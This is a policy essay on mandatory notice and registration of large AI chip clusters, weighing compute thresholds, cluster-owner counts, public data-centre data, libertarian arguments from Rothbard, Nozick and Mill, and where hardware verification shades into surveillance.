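A developer may not need one large cluster either. Chips in an ordinary training run exchange results constantly, which requires very fast links, but newer methods let groups of chips work separately for a while and exchange much less data. Barnett cites recent research on these methods by frontier companies and smaller groups. In the best-known early run over ordinary internet connections, the start-up Prime Intellect used machines on three continents in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a model with ten billion parameters, on about a trillion fragments of text.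 By the usual rule of thumb that took 6 × 10²² operations, about an eight-thousandth of the compute behind xAI's Grok 4. The methods have improved since, but Barnett still treats training the most dangerous models on scattered small clusters as something further advances might permit. If they do, the networking conditions in Biden's order and the BIS draft would fail badly, since a company using slow links would have owed no report, however many chips it had.

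Some dangerous models don't need much compute. Egan and Heim acknowledged that specialised models of modest size already raised concerns about biological and chemical weapons. Biden's order accounted for this by setting a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for biological models. About 100 H100s, costing roughly $3 million, could reach that threshold in a month. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) objects more broadly that policymakers treated the claim that compute limits frontier research as if it showed that compute indicates the risk of weapons. The objection seems right for specialised models but overstated for general ones, whose ability to help with weapons has some connection to their other abilities.

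The first claim survives only for the first system to reach a given level of danger, because somebody has to train a strong model before anyone can distil or fine-tune it. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an essay from the GPT-4 period, argued that frontier language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute, so new dangers would probably appear in them first. Developers still spend as if they believe this. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The first dangerous system will therefore probably need a great deal of hardware, while later ones that are equally dangerous will need less and less. A warning about the first is valuable if the others are several years behind, but if they follow within months, officials may have little time to act on it.

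### Harmless buyers and dangerous non-buyers

Most people who buy large clusters are not building anything alarming. Weather forecasting, the usual example of an innocent use, is a weak one here because a weather agency would need a machine much larger than Frontier, the government supercomputer in Tennessee, to reach the reporting threshold in Biden's order. Frontier has about 38,000 processors, and even at the lower precision that AI training uses, their combined speed is about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, a seventh of the threshold.

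Recommender systems are a better example, since the companies that run them also own some of the world's largest clusters. Data centres that only run finished models for paying customers are another. Epoch AI concludes that most AI compute probably does not go to the leading developers. Even OpenAI was using less than a tenth of the world total at the end of 2025.

A false alarm under a notice rule leaves an innocent buyer with some paperwork, while under a licensing rule it could block the purchase. Supporters can fairly say they chose notice for this reason. But if most filers are harmless, officials who want to find the others have to ask what the hardware is for, and the short form grows into something like the questionnaire BIS drafted in 2024.

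The omissions are worse, because most frontier developers rent their chips, and a purchase rule applies to the company that owns them. Heim and Koessler put the rental cost of a 10²⁶-operation training run at about $70 million in 2024, on optimistic assumptions about price, while buying enough H100s to reach the hardware threshold cost about $3 billion. A developer could therefore train a reportable model for roughly a fortieth of the cost of buying a reportable cluster.

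Winter and Bullock say that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, many of them critical, and they think that releasing a similar model to the public without warning would probably have been legal. If the hardware duty in Biden's order had still been in force, Amazon and Anthropic's other suppliers would have reported the locations and speeds of their clusters. Those reports would not have shown that a model could break into computers. A report by the developer on its safety tests, the kind Winter and Bullock favour, could have shown this.

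A purchase rule would also miss someone who stole a trained model, because they would not need to buy enough chips to trigger a report. According to Barnett, the weights of the leading openly published models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and a model that needed 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a cluster of only a few.

### How many owners would have to report

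The second claim, that the government can learn of large acquisitions cheaply, is the strongest of the four. Convergence Analysis estimated that Nvidia and AMD made over 95% of sales of high-end AI chips, so a registry could begin with the records of two or three companies. It would have to deal separately with Google and Amazon, which design chips for their own data centres and mostly rent them out instead of selling them. A rule that covered only purchases would miss these chips, which is a good reason for the broader wording in Biden's order.

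Public data allow a rough count of the owners above the order's threshold of 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s. The first site Epoch AI observed at that size was SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis, in September 2024, almost a year after Biden signed the order. Sites belonging to Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have since held the record for size, so at least four companies have passed the threshold.

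The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch AI attributes 71% of them to the five largest cloud and internet companies, which leaves about 5.8 million. If these had been divided into clusters exactly at the threshold, one per owner, there would have been 58 other owners. Adding the five companies gives an upper limit of 63 owners with clusters that large.

The true number must be much smaller, because many of those chips sit in clusters well below the threshold. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), compiled by an investment firm, lists an 8,192-chip cluster at the cloud company CoreWeave and a 13,800-chip cluster belonging to the French developer Mistral. Both use recent Nvidia chips, but even the Mistral cluster reaches only about a third of the threshold. The index also lists the data-centre company IREN's order for 50,000 chips,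 which would narrowly exceed the threshold once installed.

A reasonable guess for late 2026 is 10 to 30 owners worldwide: the five large cloud and internet companies, SpaceXAI, a few specialist cloud firms, some Chinese companies and perhaps one or two state-backed projects. An American rule would apply to only some of these. BIS's 2024 estimate of zero to 15 companies still looks fairly accurate.

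Egan and Heim expected nearly all users to be either far below a threshold or far above it, which would make borderline cases rare. That may not hold for much longer. They were writing about cloud customers in 2023, but more cluster owners now fall in between, including CoreWeave, Mistral and IREN. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's newer site, would reach 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026, which would make the reporting threshold a fourteenth of the largest site in the world. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) also forecasts a rise in the number of large models, with 81 above 10²⁶ operations by the end of 2028. To keep the list of filers short, officials would have to raise the hardware threshold even as better algorithms gave them a reason to lower it.

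Winter and Bullock describe the burden of the 2024 draft as roughly five companies each sending one email every few months. That leaves out the questionnaire that would have followed the email, though the expense would have been negligible for a large technology company. They also report that the AI companies due to file did not object to the basic idea, although OpenAI and Anthropic asked for changes to what they would report and how often, and stressed that the information must be kept secure.

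The government's costs are less certain. Convergence Analysis described BIS as severely underfunded and doubted that it could enforce a registry without more money. A buyer with something to hide might split a purchase between shell companies, and Barnett notes that smuggled chips may leave no formal record. Finding such buyers would take investigators. Microsoft is probably willing to report its clusters, but the low cost estimates assume that everyone with a reportable cluster is.

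### What officials could do with a notice

A pure notice rule gives officials no power to refuse a purchase or demand to inspect the building, so they can do very little when they learn of a lawful domestic purchase. The agency can ask more questions, if the rule provides for them, and seek penalties for false answers. It can also invite the company to discuss its next model under the voluntary framework that President Trump ordered in June 2026, although it could do that without a notice.

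If the buyer has foreign owners or plans to ship the chips abroad, officials have more options, because export controls may already require a licence. A notice could bring such a case to their attention. Egan and Heim's scheme would have depended on both reporting and the power to act on it. Providers would identify worrying customers, and BIS could then impose restrictions on serving those with military or intelligence links. Officials would also have been able to order a provider to pause or stop serving anyone who violated the scheme. These powers would make the information much more useful, but they go well beyond notice.

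The same is true of the registries. Marsh wants one so that the United States can enter an agreement limiting AI development, and Al Ramiah and colleagues want one so that governments can enforce a pause. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours strict international limits on AI, recommends mandatory reporting of hardware stockpiles so that governments keep the option of restraint. Convergence Analysis says a registry would restrict nothing by itself but would make restrictions, such as limits on a company's compute, more feasible. That gives people who expect to need those restrictions an excellent reason to start collecting the information, and gives opponents of the restrictions a reason to object.

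Winter and Bullock's answer does not depend on wanting restrictions. A government that understands the industry can prepare without coercing anyone, for instance by hiring specialists or strengthening its own computer security. They accept that regulators given a hammer might "hallucinate nails", and they propose oversight by elected officials as the safeguard. The argument is respectable, but most of the understanding they have in mind would come from developers' safety tests and security measures. A list of buildings with their computing speeds would add little to it.

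Experience under Biden's order could in principle settle some of this. Winter and Bullock say that the federal government collected information about frontier models through BIS, and they attribute the collection to the proposed rule. But BIS never made that rule final, and the compulsory answers came from its January 2024 survey. Their account lists what companies had to disclose, such as test results and the protection of model weights, but not what officials did with the answers. To support the third claim, one would want a case in which a filing led an agency to test a model, fix a weakness or drop a mistaken plan. Even a good example would mostly support reporting by developers, since BIS surveyed only them.

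### What a government can learn without a notice

Much of what Biden's order would have required cluster owners to report is now on the internet. Epoch AI publishes its estimates for large sites in a free database, *AI data centers* (2026), last updated on 23 November 2026. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a chart based on the same data, shows 86 sites. Not all of them would exceed the order's threshold. SpaceXAI's site in Atlanta, for example, has about 11,000 H100s and some older chips. But Epoch's records name all four companies that have certainly passed the threshold and give locations and estimated computing power, which is all the order required in its hardware report.

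The public data may arrive sooner than mandatory notice would. The largest data centres take up to two years to build from empty land, and permits and foundations are visible for much of that time. The BIS draft would have required notice of plans only six months ahead.

These sources have gaps. Epoch AI infers who owns Nvidia's chips partly from analysts' estimates and from Nvidia's own statements that its four or five largest customers supply about half of its data-centre revenue. That method measures Microsoft's holdings well but is bad at finding the twentieth-largest buyer. The database marks some owners and users as only likely or speculative. The chart fills the time between satellite passes by drawing a line. Only three of the 86 sites are in China, which reflects what outsiders can verify there rather than how much China has built. But an American notice rule would not fill that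 gap, because it would not apply to a Chinese company's data centre in China.

Governments can also see more than Epoch AI can. Marsh thinks American intelligence agencies could identify a high proportion of the world's compute without other countries' cooperation, because data centres are large and run hot. For domestic sites, Marsh suggests that the government might use existing powers to demand industrial information, though it is disputed whether those powers extend that far. Having intelligence agencies look for American companies' property also may not be less intrusive than sending the companies a form. A civil libertarian might well prefer the form, because it at least lets the company know what the government has asked for.

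Supporters have a better reply, which is that mandatory reports would be more reliable. Epoch AI depends partly on what companies choose to announce, and a company that wanted to conceal a purchase could say less. A legal duty to report makes concealment an offence and gives officials a sworn figure to compare with a seller's invoices or an AI developer's own account. Heim and colleagues want providers' records for much the same purpose. The added reliability would matter a great deal if the government had to enforce a limit on training or prove to China that it was keeping one, but much less if the aim is general awareness, for which an estimate usually within 40% of the true figure is enough.

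That makes the fourth claim harder for supporters to defend. A simple notice of hardware purchases intrudes very little, but most of what it would reveal about the largest American sites is already public. To learn who rents the machines and how dangerous the results are, a government has to question cloud providers and developers, which is more useful but also much more intrusive than asking who bought the chips.

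## The libertarian argument from property and liberty

The natural-rights objection concerns what a state may force people to do, so it would stand even if a notice rule cost almost nothing and gave officials exactly the information they needed. The argument runs:

1. Buying and owning hardware violates no one's rights.
2. The state may compel people only to prevent or repair violations of rights.
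3. A duty to report, backed by penalties, is compulsion.
4. The possibility that some owners will later do harm does not justify compelling all of them.
5. A notice rule is therefore unjust.

A supporter of notice can accept the first three premises and reply that notice is a way to prevent violations, which the second premise allows. The argument therefore depends mostly on the fourth premise, about which libertarian writers disagree.

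BIS wanted its 2024 reports partly to help the government decide whether to stimulate AI development. That official reason for notice has nothing to do with anyone's rights, so it fails even before the fourth premise. BIS's interest in military suppliers is more debatable, since even a minimal state has an army.

### Property, and what the state may compel

Murray Rothbard gives the plainest defence of the first premise in *Law, Property Rights, and Air Pollution* (1982). He starts from the axioms that people own their bodies and any unowned resource they are the first to use. They may then exchange what they own. A company that buys chips from Nvidia acquires them by exchange and so owns them. Competitors may suffer, but Rothbard holds that owners have a right to the physical integrity of their property, not to its market value. A start-up therefore has no claim against a rival for buying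 a bigger cluster, just as a maker of razor blades has none against a competitor for selling a better blade.

Noise from a data centre could count as a physical invasion of the land next door, but the neighbour can sue over it without knowing how many chips are inside.

Nearly every owner of a large cluster is a corporation, and a critic might doubt that corporations have natural rights. Rothbard thinks that only individuals act and that "corporation" is a name for a group of them. On that view, the rights at stake presumably belong to the shareholders.

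For the second premise, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* cites Nozick's last book, where he says that a society may coercively demand only "the ethics of respect", meaning negative rights, which oblige other people to refrain from doing things. Someone who buys chips without telling anyone has broken no such obligation. Rothbard similarly describes criminal law as a set of prohibitions, whereas a notice rule requires people to do something.

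*Anarchy, State, and Utopia* gives a reason for being this strict. Nozick imagines people without a government who hire agencies to protect them, and he insists that an agency has only the rights its clients transfer to it. If one person has no right to force a neighbour to list the computers in his house, a million people can't gain that right by joining together. A supporter of mandatory notice has to explain either where the state gets the right or why individuals already had it.

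The utilitarian John Stuart Mill would not have accepted the second premise in this form. In *On Liberty* (1859), he calls trade "a social act" and says that it comes within society's jurisdiction. He favours free trade because it produces cheap and good products, and he says that this argument is different from his principle of liberty. He does think that making a good hard to obtain raises a question of liberty, but for the buyer rather than the seller. By that standard, requiring Nvidia to keep sales records would hardly raise an issue of principle.

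The third premise is the easiest to defend. In Nozick's terms, a system forbids an act if it penalises the act beyond making the offender compensate any victims. A fine for an unreported cluster fits this definition, and there are no victims to compensate. The rule therefore forbids buying a large cluster without reporting it. This compulsion is slight, but the premise sets no minimum.

Nozick does accept one duty to identify oneself. He pictures each person's rights as a boundary that others may not cross without consent, and he allows penalties for people who cross certain boundaries and then "fail to identify themselves". A driver who leaves the scene of a crash is an example. A company that has only bought chips has not crossed anyone's boundary, so this duty does not apply to it.

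### Nozick on risky acts

Nozick saw that risk was a serious difficulty for his own theory. Almost everything people do has some small chance of injuring someone, so he asks how small a chance of violating a right is itself a violation. One possible answer is to multiply the probability of the harm by its size, and to forbid any act for which the product reaches a fixed amount. But the natural-rights tradition holds that stealing a penny violates a right, so it can hardly set the amount above a penny. Suppose that a death counts as a loss of $10 million. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing a particular person then comes to

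$10,000,000 × 10⁻⁹ = $0.01,

and the state would have to forbid it. It would be hard to drive across a town without imposing more risk than that on somebody. Nozick concluded that nobody had yet found a satisfactory way to draw the line.

He was left with three ways to treat a risky act. Society could forbid it, allow it if the person responsible compensates anyone he harms, or allow it if he compensates everyone he puts at risk. Prohibition is sometimes reasonable, because some people cannot afford to pay for the harm they might do and money can't compensate someone who has died. But those whom a prohibition makes safer must compensate anyone it puts at a disadvantage compared with ordinary life. If they forbid an epileptic to drive, they must help pay for his taxis. They owe nothing to a manufacturer they stop from using an efficient but very risky process, because he has other ways to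 make a living.

An AI developer looks more like the manufacturer than the epileptic. If training a very capable model is dangerous in itself, then under the argument in Nozick's fourth chapter, other people could stop the training without compensating the developer. But that argument applies to the dangerous process, and the chapter does not discuss a manufacturer who has bought the equipment but not yet switched it on.

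Nozick discusses preparations in his sixth chapter, using the example of two countries. A country may strike first if its neighbour is about to use a weapon, even one with only a small chance of working. It may not strike merely because the neighbour is growing stronger and might attack some day, even if neutral experts think that attack equally likely. The cases differ morally because in the second the neighbour would still have to decide to do wrong. Nozick tentatively proposes that it is wrong to forbid an act that is harmless without a further wrong decision, unless the act is a planned step towards that wrong.

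A company accumulating chips resembles the country that is growing stronger. Nozick extends the principle to "preventive restraint", his term for restricting people to reduce the risk that they will violate rights. His examples include gun control and making some individuals "report to an official once a week". The BIS rule would fit this definition, although it called for quarterly reports and did not single out anyone as dangerous. Nozick says such restraint is impermissible when the feared harm depends on decisions that people have not yet made.

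This deals fairly well with misuse, since a company that buys chips and later builds a cyberweapon has made a further decision to do wrong. Accidents are harder, because a developer might train a model for respectable reasons and the model might do terrible damage without anyone having decided to do wrong. Nozick groups such cases with the risky factory process, and he allows others to forbid such acts when the danger is great enough. Buying the chips is still one step earlier, because the owner has to start the training run. But Nozick adds that starting a dangerous process can count as such an act even if the agent must later reaffirm an old decision, and a company that buys 100,000 chips to train a particular model has arguably made its decision already.

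So a follower of Nozick could support requiring notice from buyers with such a plan, if the training really was dangerous. The same reasoning would not apply to a company that wants the chips to recommend videos.

Nozick would also want the government to consider paying for the reports. He thinks compensation for "minor prohibitions and requirements" would be easy to provide, and perhaps appropriate even for people the requirement does not disadvantage. BIS expected its rule to take 5,000 hours a year, so paying for that time at $100 an hour would cost the government $500,000 a year.

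Neither side should rely heavily on Nozick's authority, however. A review in the libertarian magazine Reason, *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, identified risky acts as the crucial cases for his answer to anarchists, and philosophers have attacked what he says about them. Rabinowitz's (1978) MIT doctoral thesis, *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions*, called his solution "radically mistaken". Warren (2026) argues in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State* that Nozick's defence of the state fails at every step. Nozick admitted that he was "not completely comfortable" relying on a principle of compensation whose details he had not worked out.

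### Rothbard's overt act

Rothbard thought Nozick had conceded far too much. According to the Libertarian Institute's *Recalling Rothbard's Epic Destruction of Nozick*, he considered Nozick's principles on risk and compensation "passports to unlimited despotism".

Rothbard holds that the law may forbid only a physical invasion of someone's person or property. A person may use force in self-defence only once an attacker has begun an overt act, such as pointing a gun. Rothbard approves of the rule in tort law that merely possessing a weapon is not an assault. In a passage from *The Ethics of Liberty* on Mises Daily, he says that a threat must be "palpable, immediate, and direct", and that any looser standard is an excuse for aggression. His example is the prohibition of alcohol in the 1920s, which its supporters defended partly by arguing that drinkers were more likely to commit crimes.

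Rothbard is just as strict about evidence. He holds that anyone who wants the law to act must prove beyond reasonable doubt that a particular person caused a particular invasion, and that a statistical correlation is not enough. His example is smoking and lung cancer, which was already a poor choice in 1982. By his standard, the crude proxy that Heim and Koessler defend would not justify any legal action.

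Rothbard recognises that his rule leaves people exposed while they wait for an overt act. He replies that the law can only move risk around, not reduce it overall. If Smith may shoot as soon as he feels threatened, Smith is safer, but the harmless man frowning at him across the street is less safe. Rothbard also argues that risk is subjective, so nobody can compare different people's risks or add them up.

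The first part of this reply is sensible when the choice is between shooting and not shooting. It is much less convincing when one side faces a few hundred hours of paperwork and the other some chance of a disaster, because most people can compare those without a theory of social risk.

A worse difficulty comes from a test that Rothbard quotes with approval from the legal theorist Randy Barnett (not the Barnett who wrote *The Closing Window*). When an attack is less than certain, an act justifies force in response only if it is more than preparation, more than "risky", and done with specific intent to commit a crime. By this test, residents may not stop someone from running an experiment with a one-in-ten chance of destroying their city if he means no harm, because he has no criminal intent. Rothbard might have found a way to avoid that conclusion, but a test that needs such a fix is a weak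 foundation for the fourth premise.

On Rothbard's premises, a notice rule is plainly unjust, but so are gun registration and, since he was an anarchist, the state itself. Someone who supports a government police force but opposes compute reporting therefore needs a different argument.

### Mill's poison register

Mill considered a very similar problem in 1859, the sale of poison. Some people buy poison to commit murder, but many others want it for useful purposes. He accepted that governments should take precautions against crime, but he warned that this power is "far more liable to be abused" than the power to punish, because almost any legitimate freedom can be described as making some crime easier. He then went through the possible precautions.

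Mill argues that the state could ban poison only if murderers were the only people who ever bought it. He would let the state require a warning label, because no buyer could wish not to know what is in the bottle. He objects to requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase, because that would make poison expensive for legitimate users and sometimes impossible for them to get. He settles on what Jeremy Bentham called "preappointed evidence", a record made in advance in case of a later dispute, like the signatures on a contract. The seller would record the time of the sale, the buyer's name and address, exactly what was sold and how much, and the buyer's answer when asked what it was for. A buyer without a prescription might have to bring a witness.

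Mill thought this would barely hinder an honest buyer, while making it much harder to poison someone without being caught. He therefore rejects the fourth premise, holding that possible harm by a few buyers justifies compelling everyone in the trade, as long as the burden is light and nobody has to ask permission.

This is the best support for notice in the classical liberal tradition, but it supports a slightly different rule. The seller would keep Mill's register, which he describes as evidence in case somebody later suspects a crime. He does not propose that shopkeepers send copies to the government every quarter. The closest modern equivalent is the record-keeping that Heim and colleagues proposed for cloud providers. Mill would also have the seller ask about the purpose of the purchase, which goes further than the hardware report in Biden's order did.

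His reason for the register also applies poorly to very large purchases. A poisoner may hope that nobody will connect him with the bottle, but if a company with a $3 billion cluster had a model that did something dreadful, investigators could find the company without a register. The register would be more useful for smaller buyers and for customers who rent through intermediaries.

Mill also accepted some kinds of permission. He thought that only people of "known or vouched-for respectability" should sell alcohol for drinking on the premises, and that they should lose their licences if they repeatedly allowed disorder. He objected to making the *buyer* obtain permission. A cloud provider is in some ways closer to a publican than to a chemist, because its customers use the product on its premises. But Mill wanted publicans licensed because he thought pubs were especially likely to lead to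 crime, and someone would have to show that the same is true of data centres.

### Permission and the burden of proof

Contemporary critics of AI regulation usually argue from *permissionless innovation*, and rarely from natural rights. Under this principle, people may try new technologies by default, and regulation should wait until someone has shown harm. Its best-known advocate in this debate is Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. In Digital Future Daily's *5 questions for Adam Thierer*, he described debating people who wanted to freeze or aggressively regulate parts of AI because of a hypothetical worst case, but were "unable to show conclusively how their fears might happen". He preferred to take each day as it comes and learn by trial and error.

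Thierer also welcomed two bills, in Montana and New Hampshire, that would protect a right to compute. The R Street Institute's *Right to compute bills push back on AI regulation* quotes him as saying that such a right "reverses the burden of proof" on digital innovators, who would be innocent until proven guilty.

Permissionless innovation and the burden of proof are separate ideas, and a notice rule conflicts with only the second. A company that has to report a purchase does not need permission to make it, so notice is compatible with permissionless innovation in the literal sense. The burden of proof is a closer question. Under a notice rule the government still has to prove an offence before it punishes anyone, but it collects information from people it does not suspect of anything. Thierer could fairly object to that, but he would then have to explain how regulators can obtain the proof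 he demands if the companies that hold the evidence need not provide any. He might answer that a list of chips is not evidence of harm, which is largely true.

Most of Thierer's criticism has been of other policies. In the interview he listed "sweeping licensing regimes", massive restrictions on data centres and chips, and new regulatory agencies, with widespread surveillance at the extreme end. His list of his own publications includes several titles from 2023 that name licensing, including one on "an 'FDA for Algorithms'". He also criticised Biden's order on the day Biden signed it, writing that it threatened to put AI in a "regulatory cage". But a successful argument against licensing does not automatically succeed against a requirement that a company file a form after the sale.

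The *Response to a NSF/OSTP Request for Information* (2025) from the Alliance for the Future, an advocacy group that opposes AI regulation, shows how easily the two are confused. It argues that Google, Microsoft and Amazon succeeded because they didn't need licences or "the permission of bureaucrats". It also argues that the law should punish misuse rather than restrict capability, as it bans drunk driving rather than cars. The comparison is awkward for opponents of notice, because American states register cars and license drivers.

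Bret Swanson, a technology analyst, argues in Infonomena's *A License to Compute Would Concentrate Computation and Speech, Stifling Both* that licensing would leave AI in the hands of a few giant companies that small firms would have to depend on. Officials could then pressure those companies, he warns, and because AI will increasingly produce and carry what people say to one another, control of computing would become control of speech. He cites as a precedent the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, a federal body set up to protect networks, which he says stretched the word "infrastructure" to cover the public's thinking and then pressured social media companies to remove true statements.

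Swanson's argument depends on the regulator having the power to keep people out of the market. A rule that only requires notice gives officials no such power, and the companies above the threshold are already very large. Swanson mentions tracking chips only once, as part of a proposal by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that also included air strikes on data centres, and he offers no separate argument against it. A libertarian could adapt his point and say that an agency that starts with a list may later seek a veto, but that prediction wouldn't show that the list itself is unjust.

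### Three buyers

The first case is a firm that buys 100,000 H100 chips for $3 billion, just enough to reach the threshold in Biden's order. For Rothbard, the firm has committed no overt act and owes nobody a report. For Nozick, whether it must report depends on its plans, and a rule that applied to every owner would be too broad. Mill would probably allow a record of the sale. If reporting took 330 hours a year at $100 an hour, it would cost the firm $33,000, or about a thousandth of one per cent of the price of the chips, which is no "material impediment" to buying them. But he might well question the purpose of the record, since the buyer is already conspicuous.

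The second case is a hobby collective. A million people let a shared project use their graphics cards at night, and each card has a tenth of an H100's speed. Together they have

10⁶ × 10¹⁴ = 10²⁰ operations a second,

the same as the firm. Neither Biden's order nor the BIS draft would have covered them, because home internet connections are too slow. But the case is a good test of principle, because no member owns anything unusual and most of them bought their cards to play games.

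Nozick discusses groups like this one, in which many acts, each too small to worry anybody, can add up to a serious danger. He thinks others may then act to prevent that danger. But he says it would be "unnecessarily stringent" to ban every such act, and without a central authority nobody is entitled to choose which people must stop. A duty on each member to report would amount to a register of home computers, which even a supporter of notice should find alarming. A duty on the organiser would be more reasonable, but the organiser may own no hardware at all, so the rule would have to cover running a large computation. Mill's principles support the same conclusion, since he says that people may do together whatever they may do separately, as long as it concerns nobody else. The state's interest therefore begins with what the group does to outsiders.

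The strict libertarian position looks least attractive for the third buyer, who wants a dangerous chemical. Rothbard has to reject Mill's register, since possessing poison is no more an assault than possessing a gun. Nozick's rule against preventive restraint seems to exclude it too, because poison buyers harm no one unless they later decide to. Anyone who finds a poison register obviously acceptable has therefore given up the fourth premise as a general rule. The libertarian can still argue that chips are different, but only by comparing the two cases in detail.

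Some of the differences favour the chip buyer. One person with a bottle of poison can kill someone the same day, whereas a person with 100,000 chips needs a building, a power supply, skilled staff and months of work, and the resulting model may be harmless. A chemical stored in bulk can also leak by accident, which puts it in Nozick's category of dangerous processes, while chips in a warehouse pose no such risk. But a poisoner can kill only a limited number of people, and supporters of notice worry about systems that could kill far more.

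### Catastrophe as a violation of rights

The most direct reply to the whole argument is that the people who would die in a catastrophe also have rights, and most of them never agreed to run the risk. If imposing a large enough risk on someone violates that person's rights, the state can act against it while respecting the second premise. Nozick suggests that imposing a risk may itself cross a boundary, and that the tolerable probability may be lower when the harm is more severe.

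A theory built on individual rights has trouble with risks that are spread very thinly, though. Suppose that a training run has a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people, who could be anyone among the eight billion alive. On average it kills one person. Yet the chance that it kills any particular individual is

10⁻⁶ × 10⁶ ÷ (8 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.25 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or about one in eight billion. With a death again counted as a $10 million loss, that is an eighth of a cent per person, well below the penny that would have stopped people driving across town. Looked at one victim at a time, the run violates nobody's rights. A libertarian who finds that absurd has to let the state consider the total, and once it may do that, a light burden on a few dozen companies becomes much easier to justify.

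Compensation doesn't solve the problem either. No developer could pay for a million deaths, and Nozick asks why some people "should have to bear the costs of others' freedom". Rothbard's position is even weaker, because he thinks employers should not be liable for wrongs their employees commit without orders. If one careless engineer caused a disaster, the survivors could sue the engineer but not the company.

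Libertarians usually answer that someone must first show that the risk exists. If an imagined catastrophe were enough, a government could demand reports about almost anything, as Mill warned. Alliance for the Future told the Trump administration in March 2025 that most claims about AI safety lacked real evidence and that real-world experience with such systems was still minimal. This argument was more plausible then than it is now, because Winter and Bullock's example of Claude Mythos Preview concerns something a model actually did.

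Libertarians who accept a state can't simply adopt Rothbard's standard of reasonable doubt when deciding how much proof to demand. Nozick's minimal state forbids people to punish wrongdoers privately by unreliable methods, and he considers forbidding a method merely because it "isn't known not to be risky". He acknowledges that his case for the prohibition rests on people's ignorance and uncertainty. A libertarian can reply that punishing someone is a use of force, while buying a computer isn't. That difference is real, but relying on it means giving up the general rule that the state must wait for proof.

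The demand for evidence is a stronger objection to mandatory notice of purchases. What Mythos Preview did gives the state a reason to question developers of the most capable models. But to justify questioning everyone who owns a large cluster, a supporter would have to show that owning one puts other people at risk, apart from what developers do with it.

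## When a record of purchases becomes surveillance

A libertarian who gave up the argument from property could still object to being watched. Since Matsakis reported worries about surveillance in 2023, critics have used the word for quarterly forms, checks on cloud customers and taps on a data centre's cables, though it describes some of these much better than others.

The law professor Daniel Solove defines surveillance in *A Taxonomy of Privacy* (2006) as watching, listening to or recording a person's activities. He treats interrogation, or pressing people for information, as a separate problem. He also distinguishes collecting information from what its holders do with it later, such as combining it with other records ("aggregation") or using it for a new purpose ("secondary use"). The sociologist David Lyon, in *Surveillance Studies* (2007), puts more weight on routine, defining surveillance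 as systematic attention to personal details in order to influence, manage, protect or direct people.

A single notice of a purchase doesn't meet either definition. Suppose a company reports that it has installed 100,000 H100s at a site in Texas. An official can estimate what the company spent and how large a model it could train there. The report doesn't show whether the chips are used to train models or recommend videos, who rents them, or what anyone types into the programs running on them. It also concerns a corporation, which has trade secrets but no private life. In Solove's terms, the notice is a mild interrogation. A libertarian may object to that too, but the objection is different from an objection to surveillance.

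Purchase reports start to amount to surveillance when they become frequent or when officials combine them with other records. A few years of the quarterly filings proposed in BIS's 2024 draft would have shown how fast a company was growing and which projects it had dropped. The draft on cloud customers went further, because it required foreign resellers to record the time and internet address of each customer's logins. People would ordinarily call such a log of daily activity surveillance, even if nobody read the customers' work.

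### Existence, workload and content

Officials could ask whether a cluster exists, what job it is running, or what text and data pass through it. The hardware report in Biden's order covered only the cluster's existence, location and speed.

Workload information covers whether a machine is training a model or running one, how big the job is and which model it involves. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests building this reporting into the hardware, so that a developer could prove how much compute it had used, or which training techniques, without exposing its secrets. When a company runs its own jobs on its own machines, such reporting is industrial inspection, like the instruments in a power station's smokestack, though the company may hate it. When a customer rents the machines, the job belongs to the customer, which might be a two-person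 start-up or a political campaign. Continuously observing that customer's work is surveillance by Solove's definition.

Access to content is the easy case, because almost everybody would call it surveillance if officials could read what people ask a chatbot about their health or their divorce.

A check on workload can turn into a check on content. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose taps on every cable that carries data into or out of a data centre. Each tap computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes and that nobody can practically turn back into the original. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* explains how an inspection would work in such a system. The inspector receives only the fingerprints, while the operator stores the readable data. The inspector later picks a random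 sample, and the operator must feed the matching data into a sealed computer that reveals only an answer in an agreed format.

This is a clever way for rivals to inspect each other without handing over their secrets. But the operator can answer a challenge only if it still has the data, including its customers' conversations, so the method conflicts with a promise to delete those conversations at once. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* also lists other things such a system could verify, including whether a data centre runs only approved models, and only for uses not on a blacklist. A fingerprint cannot show what a conversation is for, so some program has to examine the text, even if the inspector sees only a yes or a no.

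MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* suggests that preventing misuse may not require monitoring people's chats, provided that every use of a model has to go through access controls, safety filters and audit logs. A safety filter also processes what people write, but it can run inside the company's system without sending anything to an official. The same article considers cryptographic proofs that a particular model produced a particular output, and notes that they slow the model by several orders of magnitude.

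### What Plan A asks for

The biggest argument about this began in July 2026, when the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published Plan A. The group's *AI 2040* announcement calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities) from 2030 to 2040, and each needs proof that the other is keeping the deal.

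Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the plan's text, set out its main demands in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*:

- Chip factories register with the government and accept inspections.
- Buyers such as Google do the same, and need further permission to resell chips.
- Data centres register too, and have to be very secure against cyberattack to pass inspection.
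- Any data centre that trains models publishes basic facts about its work, such as the size of its training runs, and must be able to prove that it is running the code it claims to run.
- The chips eventually carry software that lets either China or the United States halt them at any time.

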